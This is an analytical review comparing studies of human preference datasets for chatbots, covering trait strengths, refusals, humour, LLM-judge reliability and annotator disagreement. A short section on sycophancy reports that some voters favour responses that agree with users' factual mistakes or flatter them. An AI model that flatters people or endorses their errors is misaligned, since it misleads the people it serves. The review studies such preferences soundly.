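Findeis and colleagues defend the weighting because, without it, offensiveness would be the most preferred trait on LMArena. The weighting is reasonable for summarising a dataset, but it makes strength depend on how readily the judge marks a trait as applying. The judge labels one response more verbose in 96% of LMArena pairs, but more concise in only 47%. Voters' preference for length is about equally consistent under either wording (kappa is 0.16 for verbosity and −0.20 for conciseness), but the strengths are 0.16 and −0.09.

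### Broad similarity, with exceptions

| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Has a friendlier tone | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Uses more formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Uses more casual language | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Uses more humour | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.00 |
| Includes more ethical considerations | 0.08 | −0.00 | 0.13 |
| Refuses to answer the question | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
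| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

These are strengths, with 95% confidence intervals that extend no more than about 0.02 either way. Nearly all are small. Length has the largest, at 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.16 in LMArena and 0.26 in PRISM. Structured formatting, examples and confident statements are also positive in all three datasets, and Findeis and colleagues emphasise this agreement. They note as exceptions that LMArena voters don't seem to favour politeness, ethical considerations or less harmful content, and that PRISM's annotators favour politer and less casual language.

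Most of these exceptions are differences in strength rather than direction. By the printed confidence intervals, only three of the 40 traits clearly change sign between datasets: casual language, follow-up questions and "contains less harmful information". Refusals and offensive language probably do too, but some of their strengths are so close to zero that rounding to two decimals leaves the sign uncertain.

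### The same data without the weighting

WIMHF's change in win rate is the gap between how often the response with the feature wins and how often it loses, without weighting by prevalence. If that response wins a share $p$ of the time, and length is ignored, the change is $p - (1-p)$, or $2p - 1$, which is the same as kappa in Feedback Forensics. We should therefore compare WIMHF's percentages with kappa, not strength.

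For structured formatting on LMArena, the two methods then come close: 24 points in Feedback Forensics and 19 in WIMHF. This table gives kappa in percentage points for the traits above and two others:

| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more polite | +41 | +1 | +26 | 34–58% |
| Has a friendlier tone | +42 | +6 | +23 | 30–41% |
| Uses more formal language | +23 | +6 | +29 | 37–59% |
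| Uses more casual language | +20 | +20 | −30 | 7–17% |
| Uses more humour | +46 | +38 | −16 | 1–5% |
| Includes more ethical considerations | +31 | −2 | +27 | 19–48% |
| Refuses to answer the question | +18 | −75 | −33 | 5–16% |
| Ends with a follow-up question | +18 | −14 | +16 | 13–28% |
| Contains less harmful information | +33 | −33 | +37 | 6–12% |
| Is more offensive | −70 | +74 | −43 | 1–2% |

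When two responses differ in harmfulness, LMArena voters choose the more harmful one in two out of three pairs, while annotators in MultiPref and PRISM choose the less harmful one about as often. Findeis and colleagues make the weaker claim that LMArena does not actively encourage less harmful responses.

A refusal wins about one time in eight on LMArena and one in three in PRISM, but 59% of the time in MultiPref. Some of MultiPref's prompts are attempts from HH-RLHF to provoke harmful output, so refusing may often have been the better response.

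The figures for humour are useful because the trait doesn't involve leaving out advice, unlike Movva and colleagues' "flippant joke" feature. LMArena voters chose the funnier response in 69% of pairs where one was funnier, and MultiPref annotators did so in 73%. They may like humour, or many of the prompts may have asked for something funny. PRISM's figure of −16 is based on about 1% of its pairs, and the confidence interval for its strength includes zero, so it is weak evidence that PRISM's annotators dislike humour.

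### Why the two studies still differ

Even on the same scale, the studies don't fully agree. They share only two datasets, LMArena and PRISM. Feedback Forensics doesn't include Reddit, so it has no forum voters to compare with paid annotators and couldn't have found the conflict over criticism between Reddit and Community Alignment. It also lacks the responses and labels of HH-RLHF, although MultiPref reuses some of HH-RLHF's prompts.

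Length is another reason, because Findeis and colleagues don't hold it constant. The longer response wins 58% of the time on LMArena, about 64% in PRISM and about 68% in MultiPref, so any trait that tends to come with extra words will look more popular than it is. Refusals are usually short, so they will look less popular than they are. On LMArena they have a kappa of −75 points, while WIMHF puts their change in win rate at −31 with length held constant, and at only −8 for a separate feature covering generic one-sentence refusals. WIMHF may also underestimate the effect, since its features fit their descriptions loosely and a noisy measure of refusal will usually pull the estimate towards zero.

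The prompts also differ: Movva and colleagues removed maths and coding questions, but Findeis and colleagues describe no such filter for their LMArena sample. Someone who asks for a program presumably picks the one that works, whatever its tone, so including these prompts should weaken any measured preference about tone.

Most of the disagreement about **informality on LMArena** is only apparent. WIMHF finds a strong preference for an informal tone, while Feedback Forensics gives casual language a strength of only 0.02. But casual language applies to just 12% of the pairs, and in those pairs the more casual response wins 60% of the time. Some of the remaining difference may come from wording, since WIMHF's feature also covers jokes and exclamations. On LMArena, the separate traits for humour and enthusiasm have kappas of +38 and +17 points.

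Oddly, LMArena voters also slightly favour more *formal* language, by 6 points. The judge applies this trait to 46% of pairs, so it presumably picks up many small differences in formality between responses that nobody would call casual. Voters could mildly prefer the more formal response in those pairs and still like an obviously casual response in a smaller number of others.

The disagreement about **follow-up questions in PRISM** is harder to explain. In WIMHF, "asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate" changes the win rate by −5 points, while in Feedback Forensics, "ends with a follow-up question" has a strength of +0.04. Weighting can't account for the difference, because both methods find the feature in just over a quarter of pairs. On the common scale, the gap is wider, at −5 points against +16.

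The two phrases may describe different behaviour. A chatbot can answer fully and then ask whether the person would like to know more, or it can ask for details instead of answering. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers treated these differently. A generic closing question has a change of +8 points, while giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions has a change of +7. Length could also contribute, if PRISM's responses with a closing question tend to be longer. In WIMHF, 10 of the 23 PRISM features aren't statistically significant, so a change of −5 might be noise.

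Neither paper reconciles these results or discusses the other's. But Findeis and colleagues have published their judge's annotations, so anyone could control for length and check whether the preference for follow-up questions remains.

### Agreement and flattery

A sycophantic response tells people what they want to hear, for example by praising them or agreeing with their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is an early example that Movva and colleagues give of research analysing preference data for this one attribute. Feedback Forensics has several traits for it, again with kappa in percentage points:

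| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with the user | +4 | +31 | +12 | 4–11% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | −36 | +29 | −8 | 2–5% |
| Reinforces the user's beliefs more | 0 | +36 | +13 | 2–8% |
| Compliments the user's question or prompt | +47 | +13 | +15 | 7–17% |

LMArena voters choose the response that goes along more with a user's factual mistake about 64% of the time, while MultiPref annotators choose it 32% of the time. One plausible reason is that LMArena voters ask their own questions, while MultiPref annotators have no mistake of their own to defend. But PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts and show no clear preference, so this can't be the whole explanation. The trait is also hard to judge, because the judge has to recognise that the user is wrong before it can determine which response agrees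 more.

MultiPref's annotators favour compliments more than those of any other dataset, even though the compliments are for somebody else's question. They also favour politeness, friendliness and enthusiasm by more than 40 points each, so perhaps compliments tend to come with a generally warm tone. A single score for "sycophancy" would hide that MultiPref has both the strongest preference for compliments and the strongest preference against agreeing with mistakes.

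Movva and colleagues call a critical stance anti-sycophantic, but a critical response can still tell users what they want to hear. For example, a response that condemns a tenant's landlord emphasises harms and negative consequences, but it may be exactly what the tenant wants to hear. The finding that Reddit voters prefer criticism and Community Alignment annotators don't is therefore weak evidence about flattery. None of the 40 traits measures a critical stance directly. The closest is optimism, which has positive kappas in all three datasets, consistent with the preference for optimistic framing in Community Alignment.

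### Asking a language model to propose the features

Testing the 40 listed traits would not have revealed that Community Alignment's annotators dislike suggestions about sustainability. Some methods need no list because a language model reads the data and then proposes features.

One of these is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), by the group that made Feedback Forensics. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a written set of principles, called a constitution. Findeis et al. work in reverse, starting with people's choices and looking for a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce them. A language model suggests principles, then the software groups similar ones, keeps a sample and tests those against the data. They tried the method on synthetic data with known principles and on human choices, including data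 from LMArena and PRISM.

VibeCheck, by Dunlap and colleagues (2025), starts from differences between two chatbots rather than between chosen and rejected responses. A "vibe" is any dimension on which people can perceive a difference between two texts. A language model reads pairs of responses in batches, which may help it find more general features than a method that explains one choice at a time.

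Both methods make it hard to compare groups of annotators or datasets, because each run produces its own features. Findeis and colleagues showed this with 1,000 MultiPref pairs, running each method once on experts' choices and once on non-experts'. Inverse Constitutional AI kept three principles for the experts and five for the non-experts, while VibeCheck produced nine features for the experts and ten for the non-experts. Neither method gave any feature the same name in both runs. Experts apparently liked "more detailed explanations" and non-experts liked "more detailed information", and it is unclear whether those are the same preference. Findeis and colleagues were testing their own tool against these methods, and they used a fairly weak judge, GPT-4o mini. But WIMHF has the same limitation, so it uses a fixed set of twelve features to compare datasets.

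The open-ended methods found traits that the list of 40 doesn't cover, such as completeness and technical complexity. They also don't all find the same things. When Movva and colleagues put the features from WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI into one regression for each dataset, 34 of WIMHF's 50 features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 were significant. That was down from 43 and 28 when each method had its own regressions, so each method had found something that the other missed.

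Findeis and colleagues also used VibeCheck to measure ten traits from their own list, with the same expert choices and the same judge model. VibeCheck and Feedback Forensics agreed on the direction of eight traits, but not on verbosity or conciseness. Verbosity had a strength of 0.23 in Feedback Forensics and an equivalent score of zero in VibeCheck.

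## How reliably human and LLM judges detect a feature

The comparisons between datasets combine people's judgements of which response they prefer with an LLM's judgements of which response is funnier, more formal or more critical. The LLM judge is GPT-5 mini for the twelve features from WIMHF and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 40 traits in Feedback Forensics. If the judge often mistakes strange answers for jokes, the results on who likes jokes will partly measure who likes strange answers.

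### How labelling errors distort a comparison

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which varies unpredictably from text to text, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a consistent direction. Random error usually makes an effect look smaller.

Suppose that when one response is funnier, forum voters choose it 70% of the time and crowdworkers choose it 45% of the time. The funnier response's win rate is then 40 points higher than the other's on the forum and 10 points lower among crowdworkers, so the two datasets conflict. Now suppose the judge identifies the funnier response correctly in 80% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to people's choices. The response it marks as funnier wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time on the forum, an effect of +24 points, and 47% of the time among crowdworkers,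 an effect of −6. In general, a judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies the true effect by $2a - 1$, which is 0.6 here. With 500 pairs the margin of error is about nine points, so researchers could just detect an effect of −10 but not one of −6, and they would miss the conflict.

Errors that differ between datasets can reverse the direction of an effect, which random error can do only if the judge is wrong more than half the time. Suppose forum users and crowdworkers like humour equally, and both choose the funnier response 60% of the time. The judge makes no mistakes on the forum data, so the measured effect there is +20 points (60% wins minus 40% losses). In the crowdworkers' data, only 40 of every 100 pairs that the judge marks as containing a joke really do. In the other 60, the judge mistook an odd, off-topic reply for a joke, and such replies win only 20% of the time. The response marked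 as funnier therefore wins 24 + 12 = 36 times out of 100, an effect of −28 points, so the datasets appear to conflict even though the groups' preferences are the same.

The jokes in HH-RLHF came from a 2022 language model and those on Reddit came from people, so a judge may well make different mistakes on the two. Different judges also make different mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing an LLM to label data means choosing a particular pattern of errors, so a researcher's estimates will depend on which LLM they picked.

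### Two people and 101 pairs

Findeis and colleagues tested their LLM judge against human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 101 random pairs of responses from LMArena for ten traits, without seeing the judge's answers. For each pair and trait, they decided whether the trait applied and then which response showed it more.

The last two columns below give Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement on direction with the two people's combined labels. With "one vote", the model labels each pair once. With "several votes", it labels each pair repeatedly, at three times the cost, and a trait counts only if the votes are unanimous.

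| Trait | Two people: direction | Two people: whether the trait applies (kappa) | Gemini, one vote: direction | Gemini, several votes: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 89% | 0.21 | 95% | 97% |
| More concise | 89% | 0.23 | 95% | 96% |
| More structured formatting | 92% | 0.43 | 89% | 91% |
| More confident statements | 67% | 0.10 | 84% | 87% |
| More factually correct | 90% | 0.61 | 64% | 78% |
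| Follows the requested format | 50% | 0.16 | 67% | 100% |
| More avoidant tone | 100% | 0.55 | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses to answer | 100% | 0.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 100% | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| More polite | 100% | 0.09 | 87% | 100% |
| Mean | 88% | 0.34 | 88% | 95% |

The two people agreed on direction 88% of the time on average across the ten traits. They agreed every time on four of the traits, but those four probably had very few pairs, because both people always picked the response in the same position, which would be very unlikely with many pairs. Agreement on the other six traits averaged about 80%.

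The two researchers, who worked on the same project, agreed much less on whether a trait applied. For politeness, they gave the same answer in 78% of pairs, but given how often each of them said that the trait applied, they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.09. Because strength is weighted by how often a trait applies, this disagreement means that the strength of a preference for politeness depends heavily on how readily the judge says that politeness applies.

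The low figure for follow-up questions is more surprising, since it should be easy to see whether a response ends with one. Perhaps one person counted "let me know if you need anything else" and the other didn't. Such ambiguity could also partly explain why WIMHF and Feedback Forensics disagree about follow-up questions in PRISM.

The LLMs did about as well as the people. With several votes, average agreement on direction was 88% for GPT-4o mini, 92% for GPT-4.1 mini, 94% for GPT-5 mini and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Findeis and colleagues used a single vote for their dataset results to save money, so the relevant figure for Gemini is its single-vote agreement of 88%. On whether a trait applied, Gemini matched the combined human labels in 80% of cases with either one vote or several. The direction scores are also somewhat inflated, because when the two people disagreed about direction,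 the combined label treated the trait as not applying, which removed the hardest pairs from the test.

The judge is least reliable on factual correctness, at 64% with one vote. If its mistakes were random, they would shrink any measured preference to 28% of its true size. The measured kappa for factual correctness on LMArena is 0.35, so the true kappa would have to be 1.25, which is impossible because kappa can't exceed 1. Either the 64% is too low, which is possible with so few pairs, or the judge's mistakes tend to favour the responses that people chose. The second explanation is plausible because the judge tends to mark the same response as more correct, more structured, longer and more confident, and Findeis and colleagues warn that its biases may exaggerate these links. If the judge mistook good formatting for accuracy, a preference for formatting would be measured as a preference for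 accuracy.

The prompt may encourage this. It lists many traits at once, which saves compute but could let one judgement influence the next. It also requires a vote on every trait, even if the judge is unsure, but allows "None" for traits that don't apply, so it is unclear what an unsure judge should do.

The ten traits did not include humour, casual language or criticism. Findeis and colleagues picked the five most preferred and the five most dispreferred traits that an earlier version of their tool had found on LMArena. The test would also have been too small for humour, which applies to about 5% of LMArena pairs, or roughly five out of 101. A judge that recognises formatting may not recognise jokes. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), human and LLM ratings of chatbots' responses agreed well on humour acceptance and social sensitivity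 (weighted kappas of 0.60 to 0.85) but poorly on whether the chatbot stayed in character (0.13 to 0.19).

All 101 pairs also came from LMArena, so the test can't show whether the judge makes different mistakes on PRISM or MultiPref, which could create a false conflict. Of the conflicts described so far, the one over refusals probably has the most reliable labels, because the two people largely agreed on when a refusal had occurred and Gemini matched them in 97% of pairs.

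### Changing the judge

A separate experiment shows how much can depend on the judge. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know whether Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google's own chatbots, so they had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same 4,971 pairs of responses. Each pair set one of ten chatbots against GPT-4o. Strength here measures how much more a chatbot shows a trait than GPT-4o does, and human preferences play no part. These are some of the largest differences:

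| Trait | Chatbot | Strength, Gemini as judge | Strength, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| More casual language | GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| More confident statements | GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| More humour | GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| More formal language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | −0.26 |

The two judges' results differ by up to 0.69 for politeness, 0.60 for casual language and 0.44 for humour. One judge rates Gemini 2.5 Pro as clearly more polite than GPT-4o, while the other rates it as less polite.

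On humour and casual language, the judges seem to disagree mainly about how much of the trait is enough to count. A trait's strength can't exceed the share of pairs to which it applies, so Claude must have seen a difference in humour in at least 46% of GPT-5.3-Chat's pairs. Gemini's humour scores for all ten chatbots are between −0.01 and 0.06. Apparently Claude counts a light tone as humour, while Gemini counts only actual jokes. Findeis and colleagues replaced casual language in their main chart of how chatbots change over time after seeing how much the judges disagreed.

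On **politeness**, the judges seem to disagree more about what the word means. Both found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was friendlier than GPT-4o and complimented users far more often. The Gemini judge may count friendliness and compliments as politeness while the Claude judge doesn't.

Most of the other results were more consistent between the two judges. Across 40 traits and ten chatbots, the judges reached significant results in opposite directions in only about seven of 400 cases. Where both results were significant, they had the same sign 95.5% of the time. The judges' rankings of the ten chatbots on each trait also agreed fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.83. Because of sampling error, even the same judge would correlate with itself at only about 0.93. On average, the judges favoured their own chatbot families only slightly, by 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude. For individual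 traits, though, changing the judge typically shifted the gap between two chatbot families by about 0.1, and once by 0.54.

These figures describe differences between chatbots, so we can't apply them directly to preference datasets. One chatbot can be more casual than another in nearly every pair, which allows strengths as large as 0.85. In preference datasets, people's choices depend on many things and most strengths are below 0.2, so a new judge can change them less.

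The problem of deciding how strong a feature must be to count does carry over. A judge that sees humour in half the pairs would measure people's reaction to a light tone, while one that sees it in 5% would measure their reaction to jokes, and people might like only one of these. The choice of judge can also determine whether a dataset is included in the comparison, since Movva and colleagues left out any dataset in which fewer than 5% of pairs differed in a feature. Gemini found a difference in humour in about 1% of PRISM's pairs, but Claude might have found many more.

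Some evidence also comes from a preference dataset. To compare their tool with VibeCheck, Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge on 1,000 MultiPref pairs with experts' choices. We can compare those results with Gemini's on the full 10,000 pairs. The experts' preference for structured formatting was 0.12 with GPT-4o mini and about 0.22 with Gemini, and for formal language it was 0.17 and about 0.10. All ten traits in that comparison had the same direction with both judges. This is mildly reassuring, but they were the ten strongest traits under GPT-4o mini, so we wouldn't expect many to change direction, and neither humour nor casual language was among them.

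### The checks on WIMHF

Within a single dataset, WIMHF uses a sparse autoencoder to determine how much of a feature each pair contains, and uses an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, only to check whether the written description fits. A bad judge can therefore lead researchers to misdescribe a feature, but it can't change the feature's effect on the win rate.

GPT-5 mini's marks have an average fidelity of 0.33, so they account for only about 11% of the variation in a feature. Movva and colleagues note that fidelity depends on how coherent the feature is, how good the description is and how reliable the judge is. We therefore can't tell from a low value alone which of these is at fault.

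The comparison with annotators' own explanations is more independent, because WIMHF never used those explanations. But the match rate of 60.4% is less impressive given that 33.3% of explanations matched at least one of four inactive features, which the pair doesn't contain. Matching was also easier because it ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature. For example, one annotator loved the idea of an alternative lifestyle in a bohemian quarter, and this counted as a match for "recommends off-the-beaten-path options", which Community Alignment's annotators disprefer overall.

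People judged the features in only one of the checks. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right. The raters judged whether a description was clear and worth exploring, but they did not check it against pairs of responses, so a clear description could still be wrong.

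None of these checks covers the five-dataset comparison, which is the main evidence for conflict. In that comparison, GPT-5 mini directly labels which response contains a flippant joke or a critical stance, and Movva and colleagues report no human check of those labels. The best available evidence on their accuracy comes from the other study, where GPT-5 mini's labels matched people's on direction 94% of the time. But that study used several votes, a different prompt and different traits, and GPT-5 mini's labels matched people's on whether politeness applied in only 62% of pairs.

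### Can LLMs recognise a joke?

Several recent studies compare how people and LLMs judge humour, and most find only modest agreement. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, had five models play Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. Over 9,894 rounds with ten cards each, every model matched people's choices more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. The models agreed with each other substantially more than with people, so two LLM judges that agree about humour may be making the same mistakes.

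Fettach and colleagues traced part of this to models favouring cards in certain positions. This bias should matter less for preference datasets, because both teams shuffle the order of the responses, which makes its effect closer to random error.

People often disagree about humour. For *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes and were unanimous on 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The LLM judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. *HumorRank* (2026) reports a result more favourable to LLM judges. Agreement between people and the model Llama 3.3 70B did not differ significantly from agreement among the people themselves, but with only 90 pairs, the study could easily have missed a difference.

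These tests are hard because both jokes in a pair may be funny. A judge labelling a preference dataset mostly needs to notice when only one response contains a joke. LLMs seem better at this. In *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025), 11 people and several models picked out the funny lines in stand-up transcripts, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all outperformed the people. GPT-5 mini would probably recognise the joke about the neighbour's rooster.

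Failed jokes and irrelevant replies are a bigger worry. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) examines oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. LLM ratings correlated only weakly with human ones, and the models systematically overrated irrelevant answers. If GPT-5 mini has the same weakness, it could mistake a confused reply in HH-RLHF for a flippant joke, as in the numerical example above. Crowdworkers' dislike of confused replies would then look like a dislike of jokes.

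### Correcting for the judge's errors

Researchers don't need a perfect judge if they also have some human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a family of methods that use a small human-labelled sample to correct estimates based on machine labels. One of them is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the corrected effect is

$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta_{\text{LLM, all pairs}} + \left(\theta_{\text{human, sample}} - \theta_{\text{LLM, sample}}\right)$$

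In the example of the false conflict, the LLM's labels gave an effect of −28 in the crowdworkers' data. Suppose people label a random sample of those pairs, and in that sample the effect is +18 with their labels and −30 with the LLM's. The difference of 48 points is the correction. Adding it to −28 gives a corrected effect of +20, so the conflict disappears. Researchers would have to do this separately for each dataset, because a correction from LMArena wouldn't remove errors that occur only in HH-RLHF.

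A random sample would contain very few jokes, but researchers can include more of the pairs that the LLM marked as funny. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that a related method, design-based supervised learning, remains valid however biased the LLM is. It requires only that researchers know each pair's probability of being chosen for human labelling and that this probability is never close to zero. They would still need to include some pairs that the LLM didn't mark, in case it missed jokes there.

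The wording of the LLM judge's prompt also needs checking. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, in which a few paraphrases of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant. In HH-RLHF, testing for "makes a joke" might give a different result from testing for "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice".

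If two people can barely agree on whether politeness applies to a pair of responses, correcting the LLM to match one person's labels mostly replaces the LLM's definition of politeness with that person's. Researchers would first have to write a definition that several people can apply in the same way.

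## Whether annotators, prompts or responses cause the disagreement

Reddit voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers are different people, but they also read different questions, compared different responses and chose for different reasons. Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a joke, we couldn't tell which of these differences made the two datasets conflict. To find the cause, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others the same.

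### Different annotators, same responses

MultiPref comes close to doing this for annotators, because its experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. Findeis and colleagues sorted the human labels into two sets from experts and two from non-experts, each combining many people's choices, and measured the strength of their traits in every set. These five traits differ the most:

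| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The direction of preference for each trait is the same in all five sets. Experts have the weakest preference for long responses and GPT-4-Turbo has the strongest. Two sets from the same type of annotator never differ by more than 0.02, so the gap between experts and non-experts in their preference for length is probably real. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo may rely more on rules of thumb. Experts may also have declared more ties, which would lower the strength of every trait.

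The gap between types of annotator is no more than 0.08 on any trait. The gaps between datasets are often larger. For example, MultiPref and LMArena differ by 0.18 on verbosity and 0.13 on politeness. Expertise alone is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between datasets on common traits.

We can learn very little about humour from this, because humour applies to only about 2% of MultiPref's pairs. Even if experts rejected every joke and non-experts chose every one, the two groups' strengths for humour would differ by only about 0.04, which is too little for humour to appear in the table.

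### Individuals within a dataset

Individuals disagree far more often than these group averages suggest. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the pairs on which annotators chose different winners, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. (This is not the Zhang whose team built Community Alignment.) Such disputes made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which three to five people score each response. The group averages can still match if experts and non-experts have a similar mix of tastes.

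To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs of responses from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of them then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. In one unclear prompt, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. The chatbot introduced itself as a server in one response and imitated a command line in the other. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

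Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disputes reflect people's tastes rather than mistakes in labelling. This is plausible, but they based their list of causes only on disputed pairs. Most pairs of responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the dispute. The stronger evidence is that some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, which carelessness seems less likely to produce. Having the same people judge the same pairs twice would help separate taste from carelessness, since careless annotators would often contradict themselves.

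In Community Alignment, many annotators judged enough responses for Movva and colleagues to estimate each person's preferences separately. They gave annotator $a$ their own coefficient for feature $j$, and assumed that these coefficients follow a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the average coefficient and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation between annotators. By this measure, annotators disagree most about the use of prose instead of lists, which has an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, but this is the share of the distribution above zero, not a count of individual people.

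The same calculation gives the size of the minority for other features. Only the first percentage below comes from Movva and colleagues.

| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, not lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
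| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emotions and psychological well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

Annotators are nearly evenly split on whether they like or dislike the last feature, yet it is among the least divisive by Movva and colleagues' measure because hardly anyone cares much about it either way. The first feature has a much smaller minority, but the people in it may feel strongly.

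These figures also suggest how much two groups of annotators would have to differ to produce a conflict. For a second group to favour prose on average, its mean would have to be at least 0.37 higher, which is almost one standard deviation of the differences between individuals. For sustainability, it would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations higher. Chance differences between two large groups from the same population would be much smaller, so the second group would have to come from a population with quite different tastes.

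Demographic groups also differ somewhat over features other than prose and lists. The weight annotators give to sustainability varies with country and politics. Preferences about well-being and relaxation vary with gender, and preferences about technological solutions vary with country, education and politics. But Movva and colleagues report only significance tests, and in a dataset this large, a small difference can be highly statistically significant. The country comparisons also include only people using English.

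A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues compares countries better, because everyone chose from the same responses. They showed 15,000 people in the five countries 20 prompts each, from a set of 60, with professional translations. For each prompt, people could pick a balanced response, either of two that leaned towards opposite values, or a default response from a Llama model. In every country, choices were spread widely on both sides of the middle. Nationality alone therefore seems unlikely to determine which values a person wants in a response.

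Some of that spread must be chance, however, because each person saw only about seven prompts for each pair of opposite values. If the researchers score the choices 0, 0.5 and 1, someone who picks among the three at random will often average below 0.35 or above 0.65.

### Communities and topics

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) studied differences between subreddits, Reddit's separate communities. A large language model rewrote comments to show more or less of 19 attributes, including humour, sarcasm, directness and verbosity. Small models learned from the rewrites to recognise these attributes. Another model then learned to predict which of two comments got more net votes, and learned how much weight to give each attribute in each of 45 subreddits.

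Sarcasm matters most for predicting votes in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about obeying orders to the letter out of spite, and least in r/HighQualityGifs. Verbosity matters most in r/AskHistorians. The attention weights are always positive and add up to one, so they measure how important an attribute is for the prediction but not whether people like it. A high weight on sarcasm could mean that voters dislike it.

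To check the weights, Li and colleagues measured the correlation between verbosity and preference in two communities, and found 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. Both correlations are tiny, with the larger accounting for under 2% of the variation in preference, so their opposite signs show at most a slight conflict within Reddit. Adding all 19 attributes to the prediction model raised its average accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.9%, although in r/humor it rose from 87.3% to 91.4%.

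The preferences that Movva and colleagues found on Reddit are therefore averages over communities with different habits. They allowed at most 1,000 pairs from any one subreddit so that none would dominate. A different limit would change the mix of communities, which could alter an effect as small as the three points for jokes.

Comparing subreddits doesn't isolate the effect of annotators, because subreddits also differ in topic. An answer to a historical question usually needs to be longer than a comment on an animated picture, whoever is voting.

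Topic can matter even when everyone votes on the same website under the same rules. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave GPT-4o 18,319 conversations from Chatbot Arena, told it which response had won, and asked it for the likely reasons. GPT-4o gave humour as a reason in 1.4% of conversations. It did so much more often than average for conversations about arts and humanities, and almost never for those about computing. People who want help with a program may not want jokes, but the responses they chose between may also have contained few.

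Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that over 89% of the reasons GPT-4o gave fit into 21 categories of preference. They claim that the categories therefore capture over 89% of the variation between individuals, which would mean that people's preferences are much more alike than the disputes in MultiPref suggest. However, they never compared one voter with another, and people who share a list of reasons can still want opposite things. For example, the list includes both "thoroughness" (39% of conversations) and "concise" (15%).

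### Same instruction, different responses

PRISM and Community Alignment measure different features even though their annotators had the same instruction. This may be because of how the responses were sampled, but the annotators and many of the prompts were different too.

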